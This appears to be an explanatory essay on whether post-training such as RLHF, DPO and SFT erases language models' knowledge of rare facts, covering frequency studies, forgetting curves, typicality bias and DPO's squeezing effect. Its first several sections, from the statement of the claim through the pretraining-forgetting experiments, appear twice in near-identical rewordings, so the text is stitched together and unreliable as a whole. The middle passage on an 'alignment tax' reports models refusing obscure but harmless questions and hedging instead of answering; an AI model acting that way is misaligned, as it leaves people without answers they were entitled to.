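# Do language models lose rare factual knowledge first during preference and safety training?

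## What the claim says and the background it needs

A large language model picks up facts as it learns to predict text. Some facts, such as Dante's birth in Florence, appear in thousands of the documents it trains on. Others appear in very few. For example, probably only a small number of web pages mention that Buffalo Bills quarterback Josh Allen gave a Buffalo children's hospital $200 for every touchdown he scored in the 2019 season. After the first, long phase of training, developers train the model further so that it follows instructions, gives answers people prefer and refuses dangerous requests. The claim is that this later training damages knowledge of rare facts like Allen's donation before knowledge of common ones like Dante's birthplace.

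A *rare fact* is one that appears in few of the documents used in the first phase of training. Researchers also call such facts long-tail knowledge, because a plot of facts by frequency has a few very common ones at one end and a long tail of facts that occur only a handful of times. The tail includes obscure people and places, specialist subjects such as rare diseases or the procedural rules of lower courts, and much of what people have written only in languages with little text online.

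### From base model to assistant

The first phase is *pretraining*. Software splits the training text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, it minimises −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole text. This sum has no separate term for facts. A sentence about Allen's donation influences the parameters in the few steps whose text contains it, and all the other steps adjust them to fit other text. The result is a *base model*, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to behave as an assistant.

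Everything after that is *post-training*, which covers several different procedures. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers to instructions, with the same kind of loss as before but far less text. Preference training uses judgements of which of several answers is better. Its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to those judgements, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that has to pass tests. Safety training aims to make the model refuse harmful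 requests, admit ignorance or lose hazardous knowledge, often using the same techniques as the other stages with different examples. Because these procedures differ, evidence that one of them erodes rare facts does not automatically apply to the rest.

### How often a fact has to appear

How often a fact appears in pretraining text strongly affects whether a model learns it at all. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this by running an entity linker, software that matches names in a text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of pretraining text. For each question in two standard quiz sets, they counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. For a question about the city of Dante's birth, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model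 with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions in the TriviaQA set when about ten documents mentioned the pair, and more than 55% when about ten thousand did.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure things are simply harder. Human annotators who were given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for 100 questions in each frequency band, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had seldom answered them correctly anyway. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the number of relevant documents affects accuracy, though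 the counts run high. When the researchers read a sample of 300 matched documents, only 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something related, so a count of ten documents may mean that only three or four state the fact.

Counting documents requires the training text, which many developers do not publish, so researchers use popularity as a proxy for pretraining frequency. The best-known test of this kind is PopQA, which Mallen, Asai and colleagues built for *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They randomly sampled facts covering 16 relations, such as occupation, director and country, from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. They then used a hand-written template for each relation to turn the triples into about 14,000 questions. They measured popularity by the monthly Wikipedia page views of each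 question's subject, and counted an answer as correct if any part of the model's output exactly matched an accepted answer. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% or 16% (the paper gives both figures), one with 20 billion scored 16%, and davinci-003, a much larger version of OpenAI's GPT-3, scored 19%.

Some of the relations in PopQA are easy to guess, which matters for anyone using it to detect loss. A person's name often gives away their nationality, and "red" is a reasonable guess for any question about colour. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on the country questions was high and showed no trend with popularity. A model therefore answers some questions about rare facts correctly without having learned the facts, and a change in how it guesses after further training would look like forgetting.

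Page views are also only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data, and they are least reliable for rare facts, which matter most here. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) compared several predictors of accuracy on PopQA using *LMEnt*, a set of models with a fully labelled training corpus. The number of passages that mention the subject and answer together predicted accuracy better than page views did. Kandpal and colleagues had similarly found that among questions whose subject and answer share fewer than five documents, counts of the subject alone or the answer alone no longer correlate with accuracy. A test that sorts facts by a person's fame would therefore treat a well-known person's birthplace as common knowledge even if the birthplace is almost unknown.

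Early papers disagree about whether larger models fix the problem. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, but so slowly that matching human performance would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters (10¹⁵ in the paper's introduction). Mallen and colleagues saw almost no improvement on their least popular questions. Gottesman and colleagues, who tested much smaller models, also found that size helped with frequent facts but did little for rare ones. The results probably differ partly because each team defined "rare" differently. These papers tested older models, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how much a 2026 frontier model knows. The finding that models recall frequent facts more reliably than rare ones has held up better, including across languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual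 Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, a 2025 analysis of the open model OLMo, found a correlation of r = 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training.

All this changes what the claim can mean. About three quarters of the questions with ten or so documents defeated BLOOM as it came out of pretraining, so an assistant's wrong answer on an obscure subject is weak evidence that post-training did anything. The claim has to be about facts that the base model got right. Call a question that a model answers correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it a *flip*, and the reverse change a *gain*. The quantity of interest is then

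P(wrong after | right before, frequency f),

and the claim is that this probability rises as f falls.

Comparing drops in accuracy can hide a faster loss of rare facts. BLOOM, for example, answers 25% of the rare questions and 55% of the common ones correctly. If a training stage made it miss one in five of the rare questions it had answered correctly and one in ten of the common ones, with no gains, its accuracy would fall to 20% on the rare questions and 49.5% on the common ones. The drop would be slightly smaller for the rare questions, even though the model had lost rare facts at twice the rate.

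### Forgetting before post-training begins

Models also forget during pretraining, which gives the best close-up view of the process. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained versions of OLMo and inserted passages about invented entities, such as a fortieth government of Mars, into the ordinary training text. They inserted one group of passages ten times at intervals of 100 steps, another ten times with new wording each time, and a third once. They then continued normal pretraining while tracking the probability that the model gave to the correct completion of 1,800 test sentences.

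Each exposure produced an immediate jump in that probability, followed by a slide as training moved on to other text. To measure the slide, Chang and colleagues divided the gain that remained after t further steps by the gain at its peak. Write ℓ for the log probability of the right completion:

R(t) = (ℓ at t steps past the peak − ℓ before first exposure) / (ℓ at the peak − ℓ before first exposure).

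R starts at 1 and reaches 0 when none of the gain remains. In the experiments, it fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of t, ΔR ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁), where a was mostly around 0.2 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Forgetting is therefore fast at first and then slow. Gains from reworded passages faded somewhat more slowly than gains from verbatim repeats.

Chang and colleagues hypothesize from these curves that if the gain from one mention of a rare fact decays to nothing before the next, the gains never add up, and the model will not learn the fact however long pretraining lasts. They call the interval beyond which this happens the *learnability threshold*. They caution that the real threshold may differ from their estimates and probably varies from fact to fact. The hypothesis fits with *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), which tracked accuracy by frequency band as models trained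 and found that the low bands settled near their final score relatively early and changed little afterwards.

The experiments by Chang and colleagues don't test the claim directly. The invented facts faded under more pretraining text, and no experiment in the paper compares well-known real facts with obscure ones under SFT or RLHF. The results do suggest why rare facts might be vulnerable. A rare fact that the base model knows has only just passed the threshold for being learned, and post-training is a long stretch of text in which it hardly ever comes up. Forgetting also sped up when Chang and colleagues cut the batch size (the number of text sequences per update) from 2,048 to 128, and the estimated number of tokens until complete loss shrank by a factor of dozens. Post-training runs often use small batches. But well-known facts, such as Dante's birthplace, may not come up much in post-training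 either.

*LMEnt* complicates the picture further, because its largest model both learned and forgot frequent facts at higher rates than rare ones during pretraining. Gottesman and colleagues labelled mentions of more than 7 million entities in English Wikipedia, including pronouns and phrases like "the team", and then pretrained twelve models of up to 1 billion parameters on it. The labels let them look up the training steps at which a model saw a given subject and answer together. They tested the largest model on the PopQA questions every 20,000 steps and recorded which facts it had learned and lost since the previous test. The model forgot 5.2% of facts with more than a thousand joint mentions, and it learned 8% of those with only one to ten. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns or forgets, and suggest that when a fact appears and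 how the text names its entities also matter.

I think this weakens the idea that rare facts are fragile less than it first seems to. Going by the definitions, the percentages appear to be shares of all the facts the model saw in an interval, not of the facts it knew.

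## What the claim says and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and it picks up facts as it learns to do so. Some of those facts, such as Dante's birth in Florence, appear in thousands of the documents it trains on. Others appear in very few. For example, probably only a small number of web pages mention that Josh Allen, quarterback of the Buffalo Bills American football team, gave a Buffalo children's hospital $200 for every touchdown he scored in the 2019 season. After the first, long phase of training, developers train the model further to follow instructions, give answers people prefer and refuse dangerous requests. The claim is that this later training damages knowledge of rare facts like Allen's donation before it damages knowledge of common ones like Dante's birthplace.

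A *rare fact* is one that appears in few of the documents used in the first phase of training. Researchers also call such facts long-tail knowledge, because a plot of facts by frequency has a few very common ones at one end and a long tail of facts that occur a handful of times. The tail includes obscure people and places, specialist matters such as rare diseases or the procedural rules of lower courts, and much of what people have written only in languages with little text online.

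### From base model to assistant

The first phase is *pretraining*. Software cuts the training text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Formally, it minimises −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole text. This sum has no separate term for facts. A sentence about Allen's donation affects the parameters only in the few steps whose text contains it, and other text determines the changes in all the other steps. The result is a *base model*, which continues text fluently but has had no training in how to behave as an assistant.

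Everything after that is *post-training*, which covers several different procedures. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers to instructions, with the same kind of loss as before but far less text. Preference training uses judgements of which of several answers is better. Its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to those judgements and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as arithmetic or code that has to pass tests. Safety training aims to make the model refuse harmful requests, admit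 ignorance or lose hazardous knowledge, often using the same techniques with different examples. Some of these procedures could easily erode rare facts while others do not, so evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the rest.

### How often a fact has to appear

Whether a model learns a fact during pretraining depends heavily on how often the fact appears in the training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran an entity linker, software that matches names in a text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of pretraining text. For each question in two standard quiz sets, they counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city of Dante's birth. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered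 25% of the questions in one of the two sets, TriviaQA, when about ten documents mentioned the pair, and more than 55% when about ten thousand did.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure things are simply harder. Human annotators who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for 100 questions in each frequency band, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had once had many documents but hardly changed on those with few, which the first model had seldom got right. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the number of relevant documents affects accuracy, though the counts are too high. In a sample of 300 matched documents, only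 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something related, so a count of ten may mean only three or four documents that state the fact.

Counting documents requires the training text, which many developers do not publish, so researchers use a *popularity proxy* as a stand-in for pretraining frequency. Mallen, Asai and colleagues introduced PopQA, a widely used test of this kind, in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They drew facts at random from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triples of subject, relation and object, and limited them to 16 relations such as occupation, director and country. They used a hand-written template for each relation to turn the triples into about 14,000 questions, and measured each question's popularity by its subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. An answer counts as right if the model's output contains an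 exact match for an accepted answer. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% or 16% (the paper gives both figures), one with 20 billion scored 16%, and davinci-003, a larger model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, scored 19%.

Guessing makes it harder to detect lost knowledge with PopQA. A person's name often suggests their nationality, and "red" is a reasonable guess for any question about colour. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on the country questions was high and showed no trend with popularity. So a model has not necessarily learned every rare fact it gets right, and a change in how it guesses after further training would look like forgetting.

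Page views are also a rough guide to frequency, especially for rare facts. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) compared several predictors of accuracy on PopQA, using models whose entire training corpus they had labelled. The number of passages that mention the subject and answer together predicted accuracy better than page views did. Kandpal and colleagues had similarly found that when a question's subject and answer share fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer correlates with counts of the subject alone or the answer alone. A well-known person's birthplace can be almost unknown, and a test that sorts facts by the person's fame would misclassify it as common knowledge.

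The early papers differ on how much larger models help with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose steadily but slowly with the logarithm of model size. At that rate, matching human performance would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters according to the body of the paper, or 10¹⁵ according to its introduction. Mallen and colleagues saw almost no improvement on their least popular questions. Gottesman and colleagues, who tested much smaller models, also found that size did little for rare facts, though it helped with frequent ones. Part of the disagreement is probably due to the different cutoffs the teams used for "rare".

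The absolute scores come from older models and are a poor guide to how much a frontier model of 2026 knows. The finding that models recall more frequent facts more reliably has held up better, including across languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) follows the open model OLMo through its training and reports a correlation of r = 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

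All this changes what the claim can mean. About three quarters of the questions with ten or so documents defeated BLOOM as it came out of pretraining, so an assistant's wrong answer on an obscure subject is weak evidence that post-training did anything. The claim has to be about facts that the base model got right. Call a question that a model answers correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it a *flip*, and the reverse change a *gain*. The quantity of interest is then

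P(wrong after | right before, frequency f),

and the claim is that this probability rises as f falls.

Plain accuracy can hide a disproportionate loss of rare facts. BLOOM answers 25% of the rare questions and 55% of the common ones correctly. If a training stage made it lose one in five of its correct answers to the rare questions and one in ten to the common ones, with no gains, its accuracy would fall to 20% and 49.5%. The drop would be slightly smaller for the rare questions, 5 percentage points against 5.5, even though the model lost those answers at twice the rate.

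### Forgetting before post-training begins

Models also forget during pretraining, and researchers have tracked this step by step. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained versions of OLMo and added passages about invented entities, such as a fortieth government of Mars, to the ordinary training text. They added each passage ten times at intervals of 100 steps in one version of the experiment, ten times with different wording each time in another, and once in a third. They then continued pretraining as normal while tracking the probability that the model assigned to the correct completions of 1,800 test sentences.

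Each exposure produced a quick jump in that probability, followed by a slide as training moved on to other text. To measure the slide, Chang and colleagues divided the gain that remained after t further steps by the gain at its peak. With ℓ for the log probability of the right completion:

R(t) = (ℓ at t steps past the peak − ℓ before first exposure) / (ℓ at the peak − ℓ before first exposure).

R starts at 1 and reaches 0 when none of the gain remains. In the experiments, R fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of t, so ΔR ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁), with a mostly around 0.2 for the 7-billion-parameter model. This means that forgetting is fast at first and then slows. The gain tended to fade more slowly for reworded passages than for verbatim repeats.

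Chang and colleagues hypothesize from these curves that if the gain from one mention of a rare fact decays to nothing before the next, the gains never add up, and the model will not learn the fact however long pretraining lasts. They call the interval beyond which this happens the *learnability threshold*. They caution that the real threshold may differ from their estimates and probably varies from fact to fact. The hypothesis is consistent with *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), which finds that accuracy on facts in the low-frequency bands settles near its final level relatively early in training and changes little afterwards.

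Chang and colleagues measured how invented facts faded during further pretraining, and did not compare famous real facts with obscure ones under SFT or RLHF. Their results still give some reason to expect that post-training would erase rare facts first. A rare fact that the base model knows may have appeared barely often enough in pretraining to be learned, and it hardly ever comes up in post-training. Post-training runs also often use small batches. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size (the number of text sequences per update) from 2,048 to 128, forgetting sped up, and the estimated amount of training until complete loss fell by a factor of dozens. But famous facts, such as Dante's birthplace, may not come up much in post-training either.

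Gottesman and colleagues concluded that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns or forgets. They pretrained twelve models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia, after labelling mentions of more than 7 million entities, including pronouns and phrases like "the team". The labels let them find the training steps in which a given subject and answer appeared together. They then tested one of the largest models on the PopQA questions every 20,000 steps and recorded which facts it had learned and lost since the last check. The model learned more of the frequent facts but also forgot more of them. It forgot 5.2% of facts whose subject and answer appeared together more than a thousand times, and learned 8% of those with one to ten joint appearances. When a fact appears in training and how the text names its entities may also matter.

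This is weaker evidence against the idea that rare facts are fragile than it might seem. The percentages appear to be shares of all the facts that the model saw in an interval, whether it knew them or not, and a model that knows few rare facts has few to forget. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained further on new documents. Their knowledge about frequent entities improved briefly and then degraded, while they mostly never learned about rare ones. Neither result gives the flip rate among known facts, but they do rule out the simplest version of the claim, in which common knowledge is stable and only rare knowledge is gained and lost.

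### Four states behind a wrong answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant how much Allen gave for each touchdown and gets a wrong figure, or no figure. The model may never have learned the fact, or post-training may have erased it. The fact may also still be *encoded*, meaning that the model can reproduce it in at least one context close to the text it was learned from, but the model may fail at *recall*, which means producing the fact in answer to an ordinary question. Finally, the model may be able to answer but have learned *abstention*, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know".

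| State of the fact | Base model | Post-trained model, ordinary question | Post-trained model, text close to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Fails in every context | Wrong answer or abstention | Fails |
| Erased | Produces the fact | Wrong answer or abstention | Fails |
| Encoded but not recalled | Completes the source text, and may or may not answer the question | Wrong answer or abstention | Completes it |
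| Known but withheld | Produces the fact | Refusal, hedging or abstention | Usually completes it |

The second column is needed because a test of the assistant alone cannot distinguish an erased fact from one the base model never learned. Erasure is hard to prove even with both models, because a fact that has not surfaced in any context tried so far might surface in another. A fact can also be encoded in the base model but already inaccessible there, in which case post-training did not cause the failure. Later experiments measure the gap between what models encode and what they can recall.

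These distinctions matter because each case needs a different response. If the model never learned a fact, it needs more training text or a search tool. If later training erased the fact, a gentler training method is needed. If the model still stores the fact but can't retrieve it, a better prompt may bring it back. If the model withholds what it knows, the question is whether the added caution justifies the lost answers, and it may. On PopQA, a base model that guesses "France" when asked which country an obscure village is in will sometimes be right. An assistant that says it doesn't know gets no credit, even though it has lost no knowledge and its answer is more honest.

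### An alignment tax on rare knowledge

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey by researchers at Google, states the claim explicitly. It sorts the ways models lose rare knowledge into four levels: pretraining, the internal representation of facts, post-training and answer generation. At the post-training level, it asserts that methods such as RLHF impose an *alignment tax* on rare knowledge. The term means any loss of ability from training a model to be helpful, honest or harmless.

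Badhe and colleagues argue, roughly, that the reward model learns from a small, carefully chosen set of examples skewed heavily towards common subjects. The language model loses reward for wrong answers, so it learns to hedge or abstain on obscure questions, or it settles into a generic style that leaves out specific, rare details. They add that heavy instruction tuning can harm calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy) on rare facts, and that models extend safety refusals to obscure but harmless questions. Nearly all of this describes knowledge that a model withholds or fails to express. Badhe and colleagues list it in their survey under mechanisms of knowledge loss, but they give no argument in this passage that RLHF erases anything.

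Badhe and colleagues ran no experiments and cite seven works in the passage. For the reward model's bias, they cite a 2023 survey of RLHF's open problems by Casper and colleagues, the 2022 paper in which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow instructions with human feedback, and an analysis by Xiao and colleagues of how RLHF can suppress minority preferences, which are not the same as rare facts. For the generic style, they cite Bai and colleagues, who trained a helpful and harmless assistant at Anthropic, and Kirk and colleagues, who studied how RLHF affects generalisation and the diversity of outputs.

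The inference from less diverse outputs to lost facts needs more support than it has been given, because a model can write more uniform poems and still know a person's birthplace. If the right answer is already the model's most probable one, narrowing the range of outputs should make the model give it more reliably. The harm would fall on facts whose right answer ranks second or third behind a more common guess, because random sampling would produce that answer less often than before. Rare facts may well be over-represented in this group, but that is a hypothesis about facts, which measuring output diversity cannot confirm.

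The survey presents its remark on calibration and refusals as the result of empirical studies and cites two papers for it. Lin and colleagues measured the alignment tax on standard benchmarks and tried to reduce it, and Peng and colleagues used GPT-4 to produce data for instruction tuning. Neither paper is about the recall of rare facts. The survey also does not describe any of the seven papers as including a test that sorts facts by how often they occur in pretraining.

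There is some reason to treat Badhe and colleagues' citations with care. Elsewhere they write that rare facts surface only under very specific prompts that imitate the original training context, and they cite Mallen and colleagues' *When Not to Trust Language Models* as the source. But Mallen and colleagues report that they tried various question templates and that their results barely depended on the choice.

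The alignment tax on rare knowledge is an inference, unless one of the seven sources contains a breakdown by frequency that the survey doesn't mention. There is strong evidence that models learn rare facts less well than common ones. Models also lose some of their abilities in post-training, at least on some benchmarks. It would make sense for them to lose first what they learned least well, but the survey presents this inference as a finding.

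## Theoretical reasons why rare facts might be lost first, or might not

Preference training changes how likely a model is to give each possible answer, and an exact formula describes this change for the standard form of training. The formula shows one way a right answer about an obscure subject can become less likely while a right answer about a famous one becomes more likely, even if the model loses nothing it knew.

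### The target of preference training

Write r(x, y) for the score that the reward model in RLHF gives to answer y for question x. For each question, training aims to maximise

Σ new(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ new(y|x) · log[new(y|x) / base(y|x)],

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers lies from the old one, and β sets how much that distance costs. "Base" here stands for the model at the start of preference training, which in practice has usually been through SFT already.

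Dividing by β and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

−Σ new(y|x) · log[new(y|x) / (base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))].

Apart from a constant, that is minus the KL divergence between the new distribution and one proportional to base · exp(r/β). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best possible result is

new(y|x) ∝ base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

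For any two answers a and b, it follows that

new(a)/new(b) = base(a)/base(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Pretraining frequency does not appear in this expression. Two answers that earn the same reward keep their relative odds, however obscure the subject, and an answer that had some probability before training still has some afterwards. At the optimum, preference training can therefore lower the relative odds of correct answers about rare facts only if those answers earn less reward than the alternatives.

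### When raters favour typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the reward does lean in a particular direction. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this *typicality bias* and measure how typical a text is by its log probability under the base model. The reward then becomes

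r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log base(y|x),

plus a noise term that cancels out, where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

new(y|x) ∝ base(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If α is positive, then γ is greater than 1. Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 makes large ones larger relative to small ones.

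Suppose someone asks where an obscure painter was born. The model gives the right town a probability of 0.20, gives Paris 0.50 because so many painters were born there, and gives ten other places 0.03 each. For a famous painter, it gives the right town 0.60, the best-known wrong one 0.20 and ten others 0.02 each. Let γ be 2, and suppose raters see no other difference between the answers. Squaring each probability and rescaling so that they add up to 1 gives these figures:

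| Answer | Obscure painter, before | Obscure painter, after | Famous painter, before | Famous painter, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right town | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Likeliest wrong town | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ten others together | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

A sampled answer is now less likely to name the right town for the obscure painter and much more likely to name it for the famous one. The average probability of a correct answer across the two questions rises from 0.40 to 0.51.

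Squaring doesn't change the order of the answers in either case, because it never puts a smaller number above a larger one. A test that takes the model's single most likely answer would mark the obscure question wrong and the famous one right, both before and after squaring, so this mechanism has not made the model lose either fact.

The way software draws answers from a model can make the damage look worse. Badhe and colleagues list truncated sampling as a separate cause of lost rare knowledge. In nucleus sampling, a common method, the software keeps only the likeliest options until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, and discards the rest. With a share of 80%, it would have kept the right town before training, since Paris and the right town together had only 0.70. After training Paris alone has 0.84, so the software would discard the right town every time. An answer that used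 to come up more than a fifth of the time would seem to have vanished, although the model still ranks it second. (Real samplers work token by token, so this treats each town as one token.)

The rule that sharpening preserves the top answer can fail when an answer has several wordings, because the formula applies to strings of text. Suppose six wordings of the right answer have a probability of 0.10 each and a single wording of a wrong answer has 0.40. The right answer then has a total probability of 60%. After squaring, its six wordings contribute 0.06 in total against 0.16 for the wrong answer, so its share falls to 27%. Facts that people have stated in many different ways may be more vulnerable to this effect, and those are often the common ones.

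### How strong the bias is

Zhang and colleagues tested for typicality bias on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of about 0.07. Going from one standard deviation below the mean to one above it in relative typicality raised a response's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

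The pattern also appeared, more weakly, in four other preference datasets, where the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. That comparison mostly doesn't control for correctness, so some of the effect may come from typical answers being right more often. In one of the four datasets, GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people.

These estimates must be converted before they go into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues computed α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For an answer n tokens long, the matching coefficient is α/n. With α = 0.57 and, for illustration, β = 0.1, γ would be about 2.9 for a three-token answer but only 1.03 for a 200-token answer. In the painter example, the right town's probability stays at about 0.20 with mild sharpening (γ = 1.1), because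 the probability that moves to Paris comes from the ten unlikely places, but it falls to 0.025 at γ = 4. The HelpSteer ratings are of whole responses, so they don't show whether people have the same preference between two bare place names.

The bigger uncertainty is whether raters reward correctness. The painter example assumed that they gave no credit for the right town. If the right town earns c more reward than Paris, its odds against Paris are multiplied by exp(c/β). Sharpening alone cuts those odds from 0.40 to 0.16. If c is above α · log(0.50/0.20), or about 0.92α, the odds end up higher than they were before training. If c is above about 0.92 · (α + β), the right town becomes more likely than Paris, and preference training has produced a gain.

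A lot depends on whether raters know or check the answer. A rater is more likely to notice a wrong birthplace for Dante than for a painter with a two-line encyclopedia entry, which would make c smaller for rare facts. This is probably the best theoretical argument for an alignment tax on rare knowledge, but it depends on how developers collect judgements. A developer who pays raters to look things up could make c as large for rare facts as for common ones.

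### Do trained models really concentrate their answers?

There is good evidence that aligned models produce a narrower range of text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions that had been through RLHF, collecting 100 responses from each model to each of 80 short prompts. With the RLHF models, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the responses on average, and about a quarter of the responses shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. Li and colleagues call these long recurring sequences *anchor spans* and suggest that they act as an outline for the response. The base models had no such outline, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model had about the same short-range variety.

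When an RLHF model was continuing its own text, the most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, the RLHF models were slightly less certain than the base models. The concentration therefore appears only when the model is producing its own kind of text, as it does when answering a user's factual question.

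Simple sharpening does not easily explain another result from Li and colleagues, who counted how many wrong words a model ranked above the right one when predicting the last word of a story passage. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average rose from 7.6 before RLHF to 10.0 after, and the share of exact hits fell from 68% to 57%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the average rose from 6.2 to 8.6, but the share of exact hits barely changed (67.6% to 66.5%). Raising each next-token probability to a power would have left these rankings unchanged. Sharpening the probabilities of whole texts could reorder some tokens, for the same reason that it can reorder answers with several wordings, but the training may also have disrupted the model's predictions in some other way. The test used story passages, so it doesn't show that facts were lost.

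Llama 2's chat version also went through SFT, so the comparison cannot show which stage is responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that attributes the loss of diversity to preference training. In Liu's results, SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) agrees that SFT does not inherently narrow a model's output. SFT can make the output more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

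Zhang and colleagues describe a prompt that undoes part of the narrowing. When asked to name a US state, models kept answering California and Texas. When asked instead for several states with a probability for each, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities that, averaged over ten trials, came close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus (KL divergence of 0.12). The model could still give the less common answers when asked differently, as one would expect if sharpening had only made them less likely. But every US state is common knowledge, so this result is weak evidence about facts the model barely learned.

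### How DPO moves probability to the likeliest answer

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same optimum as RLHF, but a model partway through DPO training can behave quite differently from one at the optimum. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises

−log s(β · log[new(y⁺)/base(y⁺)] − β · log[new(y⁻)/base(y⁻)]),

where s is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two terms counts. The loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster, and researchers have repeatedly seen this happen.

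Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain where the probability goes when training makes a rejected option less likely. A language model computes a score for each option and turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. For a single token, a gradient step of size η against the rejected option lowers that option's score and raises the score of every other option i by η · pᵢ, where pᵢ is the option's current probability. The score of an option at 0.50 therefore rises much more than the score of one at 0.03. Ren and Sutherland call the result the *squeezing effect*. They prove for a simple classifier that the rejected option's probability must fall and that the probability of the likeliest other option must rise. They also describe looser tendencies, in which options that already have high probability generally gain,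 unlikely ones generally lose, and the effect is stronger when the rejected option was very unlikely to begin with.

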